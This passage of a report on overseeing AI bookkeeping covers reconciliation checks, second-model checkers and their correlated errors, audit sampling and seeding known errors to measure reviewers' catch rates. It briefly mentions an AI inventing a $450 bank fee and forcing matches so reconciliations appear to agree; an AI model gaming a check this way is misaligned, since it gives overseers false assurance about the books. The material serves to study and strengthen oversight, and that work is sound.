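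An 80% catch rate for close review is plausible only if the bookkeeper can ask the owner about unclear purchases, since the bookkeeper cannot learn who was at the table by studying a restaurant receipt for 2.4 minutes. The firm also has to check some of the 1,850 entries it left out of close review to learn what share of the errors its filters select.

### Reviewing by supplier and by account

Sorting entries by supplier instead of by date puts related entries together, so the reviewer can compare them. The two copies of a $750 bill then appear on neighbouring lines, and the $12,000 payment to Halden Engineering stands out below three smaller ones for servicing. A gap in a monthly series may mean that a bill is missing.

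A reviewer who finds one misfiled payment should check the supplier's other payments before moving on. Harris notes that coding errors generally do not fall at random within a batch, and Lonkar warns against treating one supplier's invoices as independent cases. The AI's tendency to repeat precedents makes this check more useful.

Sorting by supplier, however, can miss an error that the software repeats every month. If it has filed the $89 server charge under Office Supplies for twelve months, the supplier's list looks consistent. Sorting by account exposes that error better, because a server company looks out of place among sellers of paper and toner. A reviewer needs both views, and the lists should cover several months so that repetition is visible.

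Reviewing entries by supplier can also be fairly quick. If the 2,000 entries come from 300 suppliers and each supplier takes 30 seconds, the review takes 2.5 hours. Correcting a supplier's usual account once can prevent a year of errors. But reviewers may skim a long group just as they skim a long list, and miss a single Uber Eats order among 40 Uber rides. The case for grouping is based on how these errors arise, not on an experiment comparing it with review in date order.

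### Reviewers who also prepare entries

Someone who records entries by hand learns where the work goes wrong. Carrasco based the 2016 audit experiment on the theory that people must learn to carry out a procedure before they can judge how well others have done it. The concern was that junior auditors no longer learned routine work because audit firms were sending it to distant service centres. AI bookkeeping could have the same effect.

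Practice helped students find mechanical errors only when someone playing a manager was in the room. Students who practised alone did worst of the four groups, finding an average of 0.68 of the eight errors, though students who only reviewed, also alone, did only slightly better. Students who had prepared workpapers found an average of 0.45 of the three conceptual errors, compared with 0.59 for the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

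Carrasco expected the manager's presence to help because people concentrate harder when they associate a superior with being judged. The person playing the manager was supposedly busy with other work, so a firm could copy this part by having junior reviewers sit near a senior colleague. But the experiment lasted one session, so it cannot show the effect of months of preparing entries.

Preparing 50 entries a month by hand takes about 28 minutes, at 34 seconds each. If the reviewer does this without seeing the AI's answers and a program then compares the two sets of answers, the work also serves as a small blind recoding. A senior colleague can go through the disagreements with the reviewer, who would otherwise seldom learn which of their own choices were wrong.

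## Automatic checks and second models

A bookkeeper has time to examine only some of a month's 2,000 entries closely, but a program can compare all of them with other records in seconds, without anyone reading a rationale. Each comparison can catch only certain kinds of error, so some businesses may be tempted to have a second AI model look for the rest.

### What each check compares

The oldest check compares total debits with total credits. It finds entries that are missing a side or have different amounts on the two sides, but accounting software normally won't save such entries.

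To reconcile a bank account, the program takes the closing balance on the bank statement, adds deposits that are in the books but have not reached the bank, subtracts payments that have not cleared, and compares the result with the cash balance in the books. For example, a statement balance of $18,200, a $1,000 deposit in transit and a $400 uncleared payment give $18,800. If the books show a different figure, someone has to find out why. The check cannot detect a payment recorded in the wrong expense account, because the cash balance is the same either way. It is also weaker evidence that the books are right when the entries come from the bank feed, because it then mostly compares the bank's data with a copy of itself.

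An invented entry can make the balances agree, as with the $450 bank charge that hid a duplicate customer payment, or the forced matches in AccountingBench. Comparing individual lines as well as totals exposes such entries. In the first example, the books contain two $450 receipts and a $450 fee, while the bank statement has one receipt and no fee. The software could also block an AI from posting anything to the bank account without a matching bank line.

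In a supplier reconciliation, the program checks each item on the supplier's own list of invoices and payments against the supplier's account in the books. An invoice that appears only on the supplier's list is probably a bill the business never recorded, such as the $2,000 invoice sent to a former employee. A bill that appears only in the books may be a duplicate.

For goods, the program can compare the order, the record of what arrived, and the invoice. Suppose a business orders 100 boxes at $12 each, receives 90, and gets an invoice for all 100. The invoice is for $1,200, but the business owes $1,080, so the program holds the bill until someone explains the $120 difference. Restaurant meals and software subscriptions usually have no order or delivery record to compare with the invoice.

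Fixed rules check an entry against a condition that someone wrote in advance. The earlier filters for purchases over $2,500 and for bills that arrive just after year-end are examples. A rule can stop an entry regardless of its rationale, but only if someone anticipated that kind of error.

A duplicate check looks for bills with the same supplier and invoice number. If the AI misreads the number on one copy, the check misses the duplicate, so many businesses would also want to compare amounts and dates. But a search for equal amounts from the same supplier within 35 days would flag the $89 server charge every month.

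Finally, the program can compare each account's total with earlier months or with the budget. If repairs usually cost about $800 a month, a total of $12,800 stands out. If the budget included the machine, the mistake would show up twice, with repairs $12,000 over budget and equipment $12,000 under. ASCPA, a society of certified public accountants, warns auditors not to rely on unsupported budget figures or dismiss an unexpected difference without enough inquiry. Earlier months are also a poor guide if they contain the same error.

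The table applies these checks to the errors from earlier sections. "Maybe" means the result depends on which rules or records the business has.

| Error | Debits equal credits | Bank reconciliation | Supplier's list | Order, receipt and invoice | Fixed rule | Duplicate check | Earlier months or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,480 invoice recorded as $1,840 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
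| $12,000 machine booked as repairs | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| $260 anniversary dinner under Meals | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No | Unlikely |
| December electricity recorded in January | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| $2,000 bill never recorded | No | No | Yes | Maybe | No | No | Maybe |
| $750 bill recorded twice | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Maybe |
| $89 server charge filed wrongly all year | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No | No |
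| $450 bank fee invented to force agreement | No | Only line by line | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe |

The machine passes the three-document match because all three documents describe the same machine at the same price and none includes an account. A rule could require the owner to state a business purpose for every restaurant bill, including the dinner, but the rule alone would not detect the error.

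### How much fixed rules catch

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) uses the annual financial statements of 43 large American companies, with one number altered in each faulty copy. A program with 15 rules, such as checking that assets equal liabilities plus equity, caught 52.8% of 1,942 planted errors. It found every mismatch between one statement and another but only 14% of the inconsistencies between years. With the strictest setting, detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered number, and the size of the error hardly mattered.

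The 15 rules raised no false alarms, but Panda had chosen rules that the correct statements were sure to satisfy. Extending the list to 30 rules caught all the errors but also flagged all the correct statements. One of the extra rules compared spending on equipment with total cash used for investing. These figures legitimately differ when a company also buys other businesses, but the simplified statements did not show those purchases. A bookkeeping rule can fail in the same way if it depends on the software having every relevant document.

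### Asking a second model to find the errors

Language models can read an invoice's description and apply an accounting rule that nobody has programmed. Early tests suggested that they noticed errors more easily than they explained them. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AuditBench, a benchmark in which models compared financial statements with lists of transactions and looked for planted errors, such as a missing row or an item in the wrong category.

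GPT-4 recognised every faulty statement as faulty and every correct one as correct. With one error per statement, it did less well at the later steps:

| Step | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the statement contains an error | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 90% |
| Find the row that contains it | 74% |
| Cite the right accounting standard first | 26% |
| Complete every step, including the correction | 4% |

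The first test was probably easy, since the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo also got a perfect score. GPT models also wrote the transactions and inserted the errors, and people checked the results. The 4%, by contrast, comes from a strict test in which a run had to pass every step and reproduce the corrected table almost word for word. Still, a checker that reports only that something is wrong in a month of 2,000 entries leaves the bookkeeper with most of the work.

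*FinMaster* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on individual transaction records from simulated companies. The twelve kinds of planted error included wrong dates, quantities and tax amounts, and transactions without an approver. OpenAI's o3-mini got 85% of the auditing tasks right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70% and DeepSeek-V3 69%. Models did better when a record contained several errors than when it contained one, perhaps because a record with a single error looks more like a normal one. When the number of transactions rose from 200 to 400, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell to 62%. Most of the planted errors were mechanical, so these scores don't show much about whether models would notice a machine booked as repairs.

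These models are old, and later benchmarks have paid more attention to false alarms. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. On errors that required financial reasoning, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicted a table, GPT-4o found 57% and the human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were right, compared with 85% of the humans'. GPT-4o had generated and screened the errors before experts checked them, which may have made the errors easier for it to find.

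Panda's test included newer models and found a more extreme version of the problem. Fourteen models each examined 43 correct statements and 62 with errors. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. Their catch rates were 98% to 100%, but this doesn't show that they can detect errors, because a program that flags everything would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, classified all 105 statements correctly. However, some altered numbers had stray decimals that made them easy to spot. After Panda rounded them, Claude Sonnet 4's catch rate fell to 79%, still without a false alarm.

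Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had detected a real difference between the numbers but misinterpreted it. For Cisco, it added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were listed as $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out the other current assets. The instructions listed sums to check but didn't mention such omissions, so better instructions might prevent many of these alarms. A business should therefore test a model on a month of books known to be correct before using it to find mistakes.

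Models also have trouble detecting deliberate misstatements. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which uses real company filings and enforcement cases, found that models designed for reasoning did not consistently do better than others. It did not test the newest commercial models.

### Why two models can make the same mistake

Suppose one model proposes Meals for the anniversary dinner and another model checks it. Both are given a restaurant charge of $260 and a history of restaurant charges filed under Meals. Meals is the most reasonable answer from that record, so a better second model would be at least as likely to choose it. If the machine's invoice says only "supply and fit unit, packing line", both models may choose Repairs because the three earlier payments were filed there.

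Models share errors even when the question contains all the necessary information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

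Taking a vote does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

Checking with a different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a system built specifically to make judgements. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the answers, as the accountants in the Digits study disagreed about accounts.

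Other evidence, however, suggests that different models often make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, check whether AI agents' work met written requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of all errors made by either model that both made, two models with 60 errors each and a 20% overlap would have 20 in common, so each could catch many of the other's mistakes. The models also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory.

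Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how similar two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together, since shared patterns make the compressed text smaller. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers to other questions as the most similar pairs.

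Giving the second model different evidence may help more than using a different model. If the first model is given the bank line and past entries, the second could be given the invoice and the delivery note. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that improvements have to come from better individual models or better source material, not from consensus. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, at the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

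### The arithmetic of shared errors

A second model's overall accuracy does not show how many of the first model's errors it will catch. Suppose two models each choose the right account for 97% of 2,000 entries, and a program flags every disagreement. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will be wrong on about 2 of the first model's 60 errors, so the program will flag at least 58. If both models choose the same wrong account for 30 entries, the program will flag only the other 30 errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often the checker accepts the errors the first model actually makes.

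Adding more checkers raises the same problem. If two checkers each miss a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m).

A correlation of 0 means that the two checkers miss errors independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. The table assumes that each checker catches 70% of the 60 errors and wrongly flags 2% of the 1,940 correct entries. It also assumes that false alarms have the same correlation as misses and that a person investigates every entry that either checker flags.

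| Checkers | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 39 |
| Two, correlation 0 | 5 | 77 |
| Two, correlation 0.4 | 10 | 62 |
| Two, correlation 1 | 18 | 39 |

The third row is the most realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, no lower than the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

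Researchers also express the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of r, this number is k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The models' agreement on those items would have given a bookkeeper reason to trust wrong answers.

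Weaker models can add more independence than another leading one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five freely downloadable models raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote did not always become more accurate, because the added models also made more mistakes of their own.

### Flags for a person to investigate

A second model can flag doubtful entries and point a person to the evidence, instead of correcting the books itself. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this arrangement for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. State caseworkers decide how much help each household should get. Under a new law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. The simulation used real records of past payment errors but made-up AI flags.

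It assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. The AI could detect wages that a caseworker had copied wrongly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the applicant had never mentioned. The same limit applies to missing-fact errors in bookkeeping.

Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below it. When staff instead searched for errors in the cases that a conventional statistical model ranked as riskiest, 25 fell below 6%. Combining the two methods brought 26 below it. In the typical state where both risk scores alone and the combination could reach the target, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much. Part of this advantage comes from assuming that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, while an ordinary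 check takes 10 minutes and succeeds only half the time. But the combination remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions.

Of the usual 60 errors, 10 depend on missing facts. At the same rates, the AI flags 40 of the other 50, along with 10 correct entries. The bookkeeper spends about four hours on these 50 flags and corrects 32 errors, leaving 28. If the bookkeeper corrected only 40% of the flagged errors, 44 would remain. At that rate, 40 would remain even if the AI flagged all 50 errors that don't depend on missing facts.

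The simulation assumed an 80% correction rate, and reviewers in the audit and emissions experiments often did worse. A flag that explains what seems wrong should make the reviewer's task easier than it was in those experiments, but the simulation did not test this.

False alarms matter just as much. If the AI flagged 5% of the correct entries along with the 40 real errors, checking every flag would take more than 11 hours instead of about four.

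### How false alarms affect reviewers

Auditors already use data-analysis tools that raise red flags. In an experiment by Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), practising auditors responded to red flags with less professional scepticism when the tool had a higher rate of false positives. This is partly reasonable, since a flag from an unreliable tool is weaker evidence, but an auditor who dismisses flags out of habit will also miss the ones that point to real problems.

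A supervisor's reaction when an investigation finds nothing also affects how willing staff are to investigate. NC State (2021) describes an experiment by Joseph Brazel and colleagues in which auditors identified and investigated more red flags after learning that their supervisor consistently supported scepticism, even when it uncovered no error. In a bookkeeping firm, a manager who complains whenever a ten-minute check finds nothing could teach staff to approve flagged entries without investigating them.

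People may also take a flag less seriously if someone else designed the test behind it. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 173 auditors read about a test that had found a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales. Of the auditors told they had developed the test, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Of those told they had inherited it, 26% said more work was needed. A memo explaining how the test had been developed raised this to 34%.

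Most bookkeepers get their tests from a software vendor. A firm could let them set the dollar limits and choose which accounts to watch, and could record whether each flag led to a correction. If the duplicate check flags the $89 server charge every month, the bookkeeper can then exempt that supplier's monthly charge instead of getting used to dismissing the warning.

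## Measuring the catch rate with samples and seeded errors

A firm that records what happened to each flag knows how many errors its reviewers found, but not how many they missed. External auditors face the same problem when they decide whether to rely on a company's own approvals, and their standards describe the evidence they need. A firm can measure the catch rate by rechecking a random sample of approved entries, or by planting known errors among the proposed entries.

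### What auditors look for in a review

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American public companies. A small business doesn't have to follow them, but it can use the same tests.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on internal control, has auditors examine a review in two ways. They first consider its design, asking whether a competent person who followed the procedure could catch a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. They then test its operation, checking whether a competent person actually follows the procedure. An outside bookkeeper who cannot contact the owner has no way to catch the anniversary dinner, so that review fails on design. If a bookkeeper has the machine's invoice but never opens it, the review is well designed but fails in operation.

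A careful review can also miss errors if it is too coarse. Suppose an owner reads the monthly accounts and asks about any account more than $15,000 over budget. If the machine's mistake puts repairs $12,000 over, the owner never asks about it, even though it cuts the year's profit by about a quarter. If a company relies on a later check to make up for a weak one, the PCAOB expects the later check to be precise enough to catch an error that could be material.

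Reviewers also depend on the information they are given. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, tells auditors to test whether information produced by the company is accurate, complete and detailed enough. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists, among common failings, not considering how incomplete information affected the person doing a review. In bookkeeping, the list of proposed entries is incomplete whenever an invoice never reaches the software.

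Finally, auditors need to know what the reviewer did about anything unusual. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a company that reviewed the costs it had recorded as long-lived assets by comparing them with its budget. KPMG relied on this review without evaluating how the reviewer investigated the differences. At another company, KPMG relied on a review of production costs without evaluating how the reviewers decided which costs belonged in inventory. That judgement is much like deciding whether a machine is an asset.

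A third case resembles approving an entry from its rationale. A company had hired a specialist to value certain assets. To judge whether the main assumptions were reasonable, KPMG only read the specialist's memo and compared some of the assumptions with the company's policy. The inspectors considered this insufficient.

The inspectors examined 64 audits, mostly ones they had chosen because they looked risky, and these cases come from eight that had serious deficiencies. The PCAOB warns that the 64 are not a representative sample and that a deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

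Overrating a review also weakens the work that follows it. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, gives a simple model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × risk in detailed tests.

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. The other three are the chances that the company's controls, the auditor's comparisons and the auditor's detailed tests each miss it. Suppose a material error is certain to arise, the controls miss 50% of such errors and the comparisons miss 30%. An auditor who accepts a 5% overall risk can then let the detailed tests miss 33%. If the controls actually miss 80%, the overall risk is 1 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.33, or about 8%. To get back to 5%, the auditor would have to test enough to miss only 21%. The model treats the checks as independent, so it understates the risk if they tend to miss the same errors.

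### What a log of clicks proves

A log of who approved each entry, and when, is evidence that the approval happened, and it can reveal missing or hurried approvals. But an approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer studied the invoice or clicked out of habit.

The PCAOB ranks four ways to test a review, from the least evidence normally provided to the most: asking people what they do, watching them do it, inspecting documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out the review again. Asking is never enough by itself. A bookkeeper will probably open more invoices while an auditor is watching, since, as the PCAOB points out, people may work differently when observed.

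A more detailed log could record which documents the reviewer opened, the questions they asked and the answers they got. This would identify reviewers who never open an invoice, but a reviewer can open the machine's invoice for 40 seconds and still approve the entry as a repair.

The PCAOB notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be properly authorised and recorded, so missing approvals usually outnumber the errors that result. An entry with a recorded approval can also be wrong. If an auditor picks 60 entries at random and finds an approval for each one, the auditor can reasonably conclude that reviewers skip fewer than 5% of entries, but the reviewers' catch rate could still be zero.

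COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies internal-control principles to companies that use AI. COSO is a committee of American accounting organisations whose internal-control framework many companies follow. The guidance covers organisations of all kinds, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). Its approaches to checking the AI's work range from redoing all of it where the risk is high to checking samples where the risk is lower, according to a summary by UWCISA (2026), a research centre at the University of Waterloo.

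Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI* says that companies should test the AI before and after they start using it, retest it periodically, and prevent the people who configure it from approving its output. A company can learn how many wrong entries reach the reviewer by testing the AI, but it also has to test the reviewer to learn how many of them the reviewer misses.

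### How many entries to recheck

Reperforming the review of every entry would take too long, so auditors use samples. If a share p of entries is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen entries include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the sample must therefore satisfy

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

The last column of the table assumes that each recheck takes two minutes.

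| Share of entries that are wrong | Entries to recheck | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 3% | 99 | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

Measuring the accuracy of the books takes more work when they contain fewer errors. The total number of entries has surprisingly little effect on the sample size needed. In a month with exactly 2,000 entries, 20 of them wrong, the sample could shrink only from 299 to about 277. A business with 200 entries a month therefore needs more than a tenth of the sample that a business with 2,000 needs.

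Lonkar uses the same arithmetic in reverse to show that finding no errors in a sample does not mean the error rate is zero. If 200 random entries are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence, or up to 29 errors among 1,964 approved entries.

Auditors use this reasoning when they test approvals. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor can tolerate a control failing 5% of the time. Finding no failures in 60 items gives reasonable assurance that the true rate is below 5%. If the auditor finds two or more, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too great, even though two out of 60 is only 3.3%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

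The formula assumes that the person rechecking recognises every error in the sample. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may miss errors in the documents they examine, and a larger sample does not fix that. If the checker recognises 80% of errors, a 1% error rate looks like 0.8%, and the required sample rises from 299 to 373. The checker cannot recognise some errors, such as the owner's dinner, unless someone asks the owner, however large the sample is.

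### Sampling by the dollar

In a random sample of entries, a $12 parking fee is as likely to be selected as a $12,000 machine. Monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar the same chance of selection. The auditor lists the entries with a running total, picks a random starting dollar, and selects each entry that contains that dollar or any k-th dollar after it.

Suppose the month's 2,000 entries add up to $400,000 and the auditor wants 100 selections. The interval k is $400,000 ÷ 100 = $4,000. If the random start is 1,700, the auditor selects the entries that contain the 1,700th dollar, the 5,700th, the 9,700th and so on. An entry of $4,000 or more cannot fall between two selections, so the sample always includes it. The table compares this method with choosing 100 of the 2,000 entries at random.

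| Error | Chance of selection, by entry | Chance of selection, by dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 machine booked as repairs | 5% | 100% |
| $260 anniversary dinner under Meals | 5% | 6.5% |
| $89 server charge under Office Supplies, in one month | 5% | 2.2% |
| The same charge, at least once in a year of monthly samples | 46% | 24% |
| $9,000 bill recorded as $900 | 5% | 22.5% |
| $2,000 bill never recorded | 0% | 0% |

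Sampling by the dollar suits an auditor who is mainly concerned about a large overstatement, but it works poorly for finding an AI's small repeated mistakes. A single wrong entry of $4,000 is certain to be in the sample, while 50 wrong entries of $80, which total the same amount, have a 36% chance of all being missed.

The method also works less well for understated entries. The PCAOB notes that an account can normally be overstated by no more than the amount recorded, but can be understated by more. If a $9,000 bill is recorded as $900, only the $900 can be sampled.

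Neither method can select an entry that was never made. To find missing bills, the PCAOB suggests starting from a source that would include them, such as payments made after the end of the period. Someone who picks the later $2,000 payment for March's delivery and asks for the invoice will see that the expense belonged in March. The same check on January's payments could reveal the December electricity bill.

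### Estimating the catch rate from approved entries

Suppose reviewers correct 36 of 2,000 entries and approve the other 1,964. A second person redoes 200 of the approved entries, chosen at random, without seeing the recorded accounts, and finds 4 errors. That is 2% of the sample, so about 39 of the 1,964 approved entries are probably wrong. If all 36 corrections were justified, the month started with about 75 errors, and

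catch rate = 36 ÷ (36 + 39) = 48%.

This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 4 errors. The 95% interval for the share of approved entries that are wrong runs from about 0.55% to 5%, or from 11 to 99 errors. The reviewers' catch rate is 77% if 11 errors remain, but only 27% if 99 remain.

Redoing 600 entries and finding 12 errors would narrow the range to between 35% and 64%, but at two minutes each it would take 20 hours instead of about seven. A small firm could instead redo 50 entries a month and combine a year's results, as long as the software, the reviewers and the type of work stay much the same.

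The firm should also check whether each correction fixed a real error and whether the second person recognises every error in the sample. If 10 of the 36 corrections were false alarms, the reviewers caught only 26 errors, and the catch rate falls to 40%. With so few corrections, the second person can recheck them all. If the second person recognises only 80% of the errors in the sample, about 49 remain instead of 39, and the catch rate is 42%. The firm also has to count omitted entries separately, using payments or suppliers' lists.

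If the invoice for a sampled entry is missing, replacing the entry with one that is easier to check could undercount errors, because missing documents may be more common among wrong entries. The PCAOB has auditors consider whether counting entries without documents as wrong would change their conclusion and, if so, look for other evidence. If three of the 200 entries had no invoice and all three were wrong, the sample would contain 7 errors and the catch rate would be about 34%.

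The firm must also keep random selections separate from entries it chose because they looked risky. Suppose it checks all 164 approved entries in its high-risk group and finds 10 errors, then checks a random 150 of the other 1,800 and finds 2. Those 2 errors represent about 24 in the second group, so the estimated total is about 34. Treating all 314 checked entries as one random sample would give 75. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the rest of the population.

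In 2024, staff at the PCAOB, the audit regulator, expected serious deficiencies in about 37% of the audits they had selected for inspection based on risk, but only 19% of those they had selected at random. A year earlier the rates were 40% and 39%, so a firm cannot assume a fixed ratio between them.

### Planting errors for the reviewer to find

Rechecking approved entries measures real errors but finds few per hour of work. Seeded errors provide more information because the firm already knows which entries are wrong. If reviewers catch 26 of 40 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. With 160 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 57% and 72%.

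Airports test security officers this way with a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, so missing it does no harm. The officer finds out immediately whether they caught it.

A bookkeeping test can work similarly by changing the proposed account for a real transaction. The tester takes a charge whose correct account two people have already agreed on and has the software propose a different one. The bank line and invoice are real, so they don't reveal the test. Inventing a transaction is riskier, because a reviewer could notice that the supplier doesn't exist, or the business could pay a false bill.

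The program should store the correct account separately and restore it as soon as the reviewer decides, before anything reaches the ledger. It should also keep the seeded proposals out of the software's memory, because approving one could teach the software to repeat the mistake. Before the month closes, someone can compare the list of seeds with the ledger to confirm that none remain. The person who plants the errors should not be able to post entries or release payments, since they could hide a theft by labelling the entry as a test.

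The seeds should resemble the errors the AI really makes. Errors found by rechecking approved entries are a good source, because reviewers have already missed them once. A tester who invents errors will tend to produce obvious ones, such as rent filed under Travel, which makes the measured catch rate too high. If the tester also writes the rationales for the seeds, reviewers may learn to recognise the tester's style. The tester can instead ask the AI to justify the wrong account, but that rationale may be more or less convincing than one the AI would write when it makes the error itself.

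Seeding missing-fact errors requires someone who knows the facts. For example, the owner could pick out a personal restaurant charge and leave it under Meals. If an outside bookkeeper asks what the dinner was for, that should count as catching the error.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when or on which entries. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable. Knowing about the tests may still make reviewers more alert than usual. A firm keeps that benefit as long as it keeps testing, but if it stops after a month, its catch rate may fall below the one it measured.

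Adding too many seeded errors also inflates the measured catch rate, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. In the earlier signal-detection example, with a sensitivity of 2 and misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, a reviewer using the best threshold catches 23% of errors when 60 of 2,000 entries are wrong. If the tester adds 40 seeded errors in one month, the share of entries that are wrong rises to 4.9%, and a reviewer who adjusts to this would catch 31%. Spreading the 40 over four months, at 10 a month, would raise the catch rate only to 25%.

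### When the two estimates disagree

In these examples, seeding gives a catch rate of 65% (interval 50% to 78%) and rechecking gives 48% (interval 27% to 77%). The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two estimates still imply different numbers of remaining errors. If reviewers catch 65% of errors and corrected 36 real ones, the month started with about 55 errors and 19 remain. The recheck suggests that 39 remain. If the gap persists as the firm collects more data, the seeds are probably easier to spot than real errors, and the firm should replace some of them with errors that reviewers have missed. The recheck is the better guide to how many errors are left in the books because it samples the books themselves.

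Seeding is most useful for tracking changes over time. A firm that plants similar errors every month can see whether its reviewers are becoming less careful, even if the planted errors are somewhat easier to catch than real ones.

### Why few rejections can be bad news

Reviewers who correct 36 of 2,000 entries have a rejection rate of 1.8%. Suppose the rate falls to 0.6%, or 12 entries in 2,000, over the following year. The vendor may present this as proof that its software has improved, and the firm may welcome the time saved.

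The fall could have two causes. If the catch rate is still 65%, the number of errors has dropped from about 55 to 18 and the software has improved. But if the catch rate has dropped to 22%, the software makes as many errors as before, and 43 of them now enter the books each month instead of 19. Seeding errors regularly would distinguish the two.

Audit inspections raise the same question. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that inspectors found deficiencies in 21% of the Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the largest firms' improvement in the latest year remarkable and asks whether it is too good to be true.

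Some of the improvement may be real. PCAOB staff attributed earlier progress to more training, closer supervision and more in-person work, among other causes. But the PCAOB examines a different mix of audits each year and cautions against comparing results from year to year. The number of findings also depends on the inspectors, not just the audits.

A high rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the software is poor, the reviewer is good, or the reviewer changes many correct entries. Lonkar therefore proposes recording four outcomes: a wrong entry corrected, a wrong entry accepted, a correct entry changed unnecessarily, and a doubtful entry passed to someone else. The approval log contains the decisions, but finding out which were right requires a recheck or a seeded error.

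### Results by kind of error and by value

Seeding also lets a firm measure a separate catch rate for each kind of error. Suppose the 40 seeded errors consist of 16 mechanical, 16 conceptual and 8 missing-fact errors, with these results:

| Kind of error | Seeded | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 16 | 15 | 94% | 72% to 99% |
| Conceptual | 16 | 9 | 56% | 33% to 77% |
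| Missing-fact | 8 | 2 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 65% | 50% to 78% |

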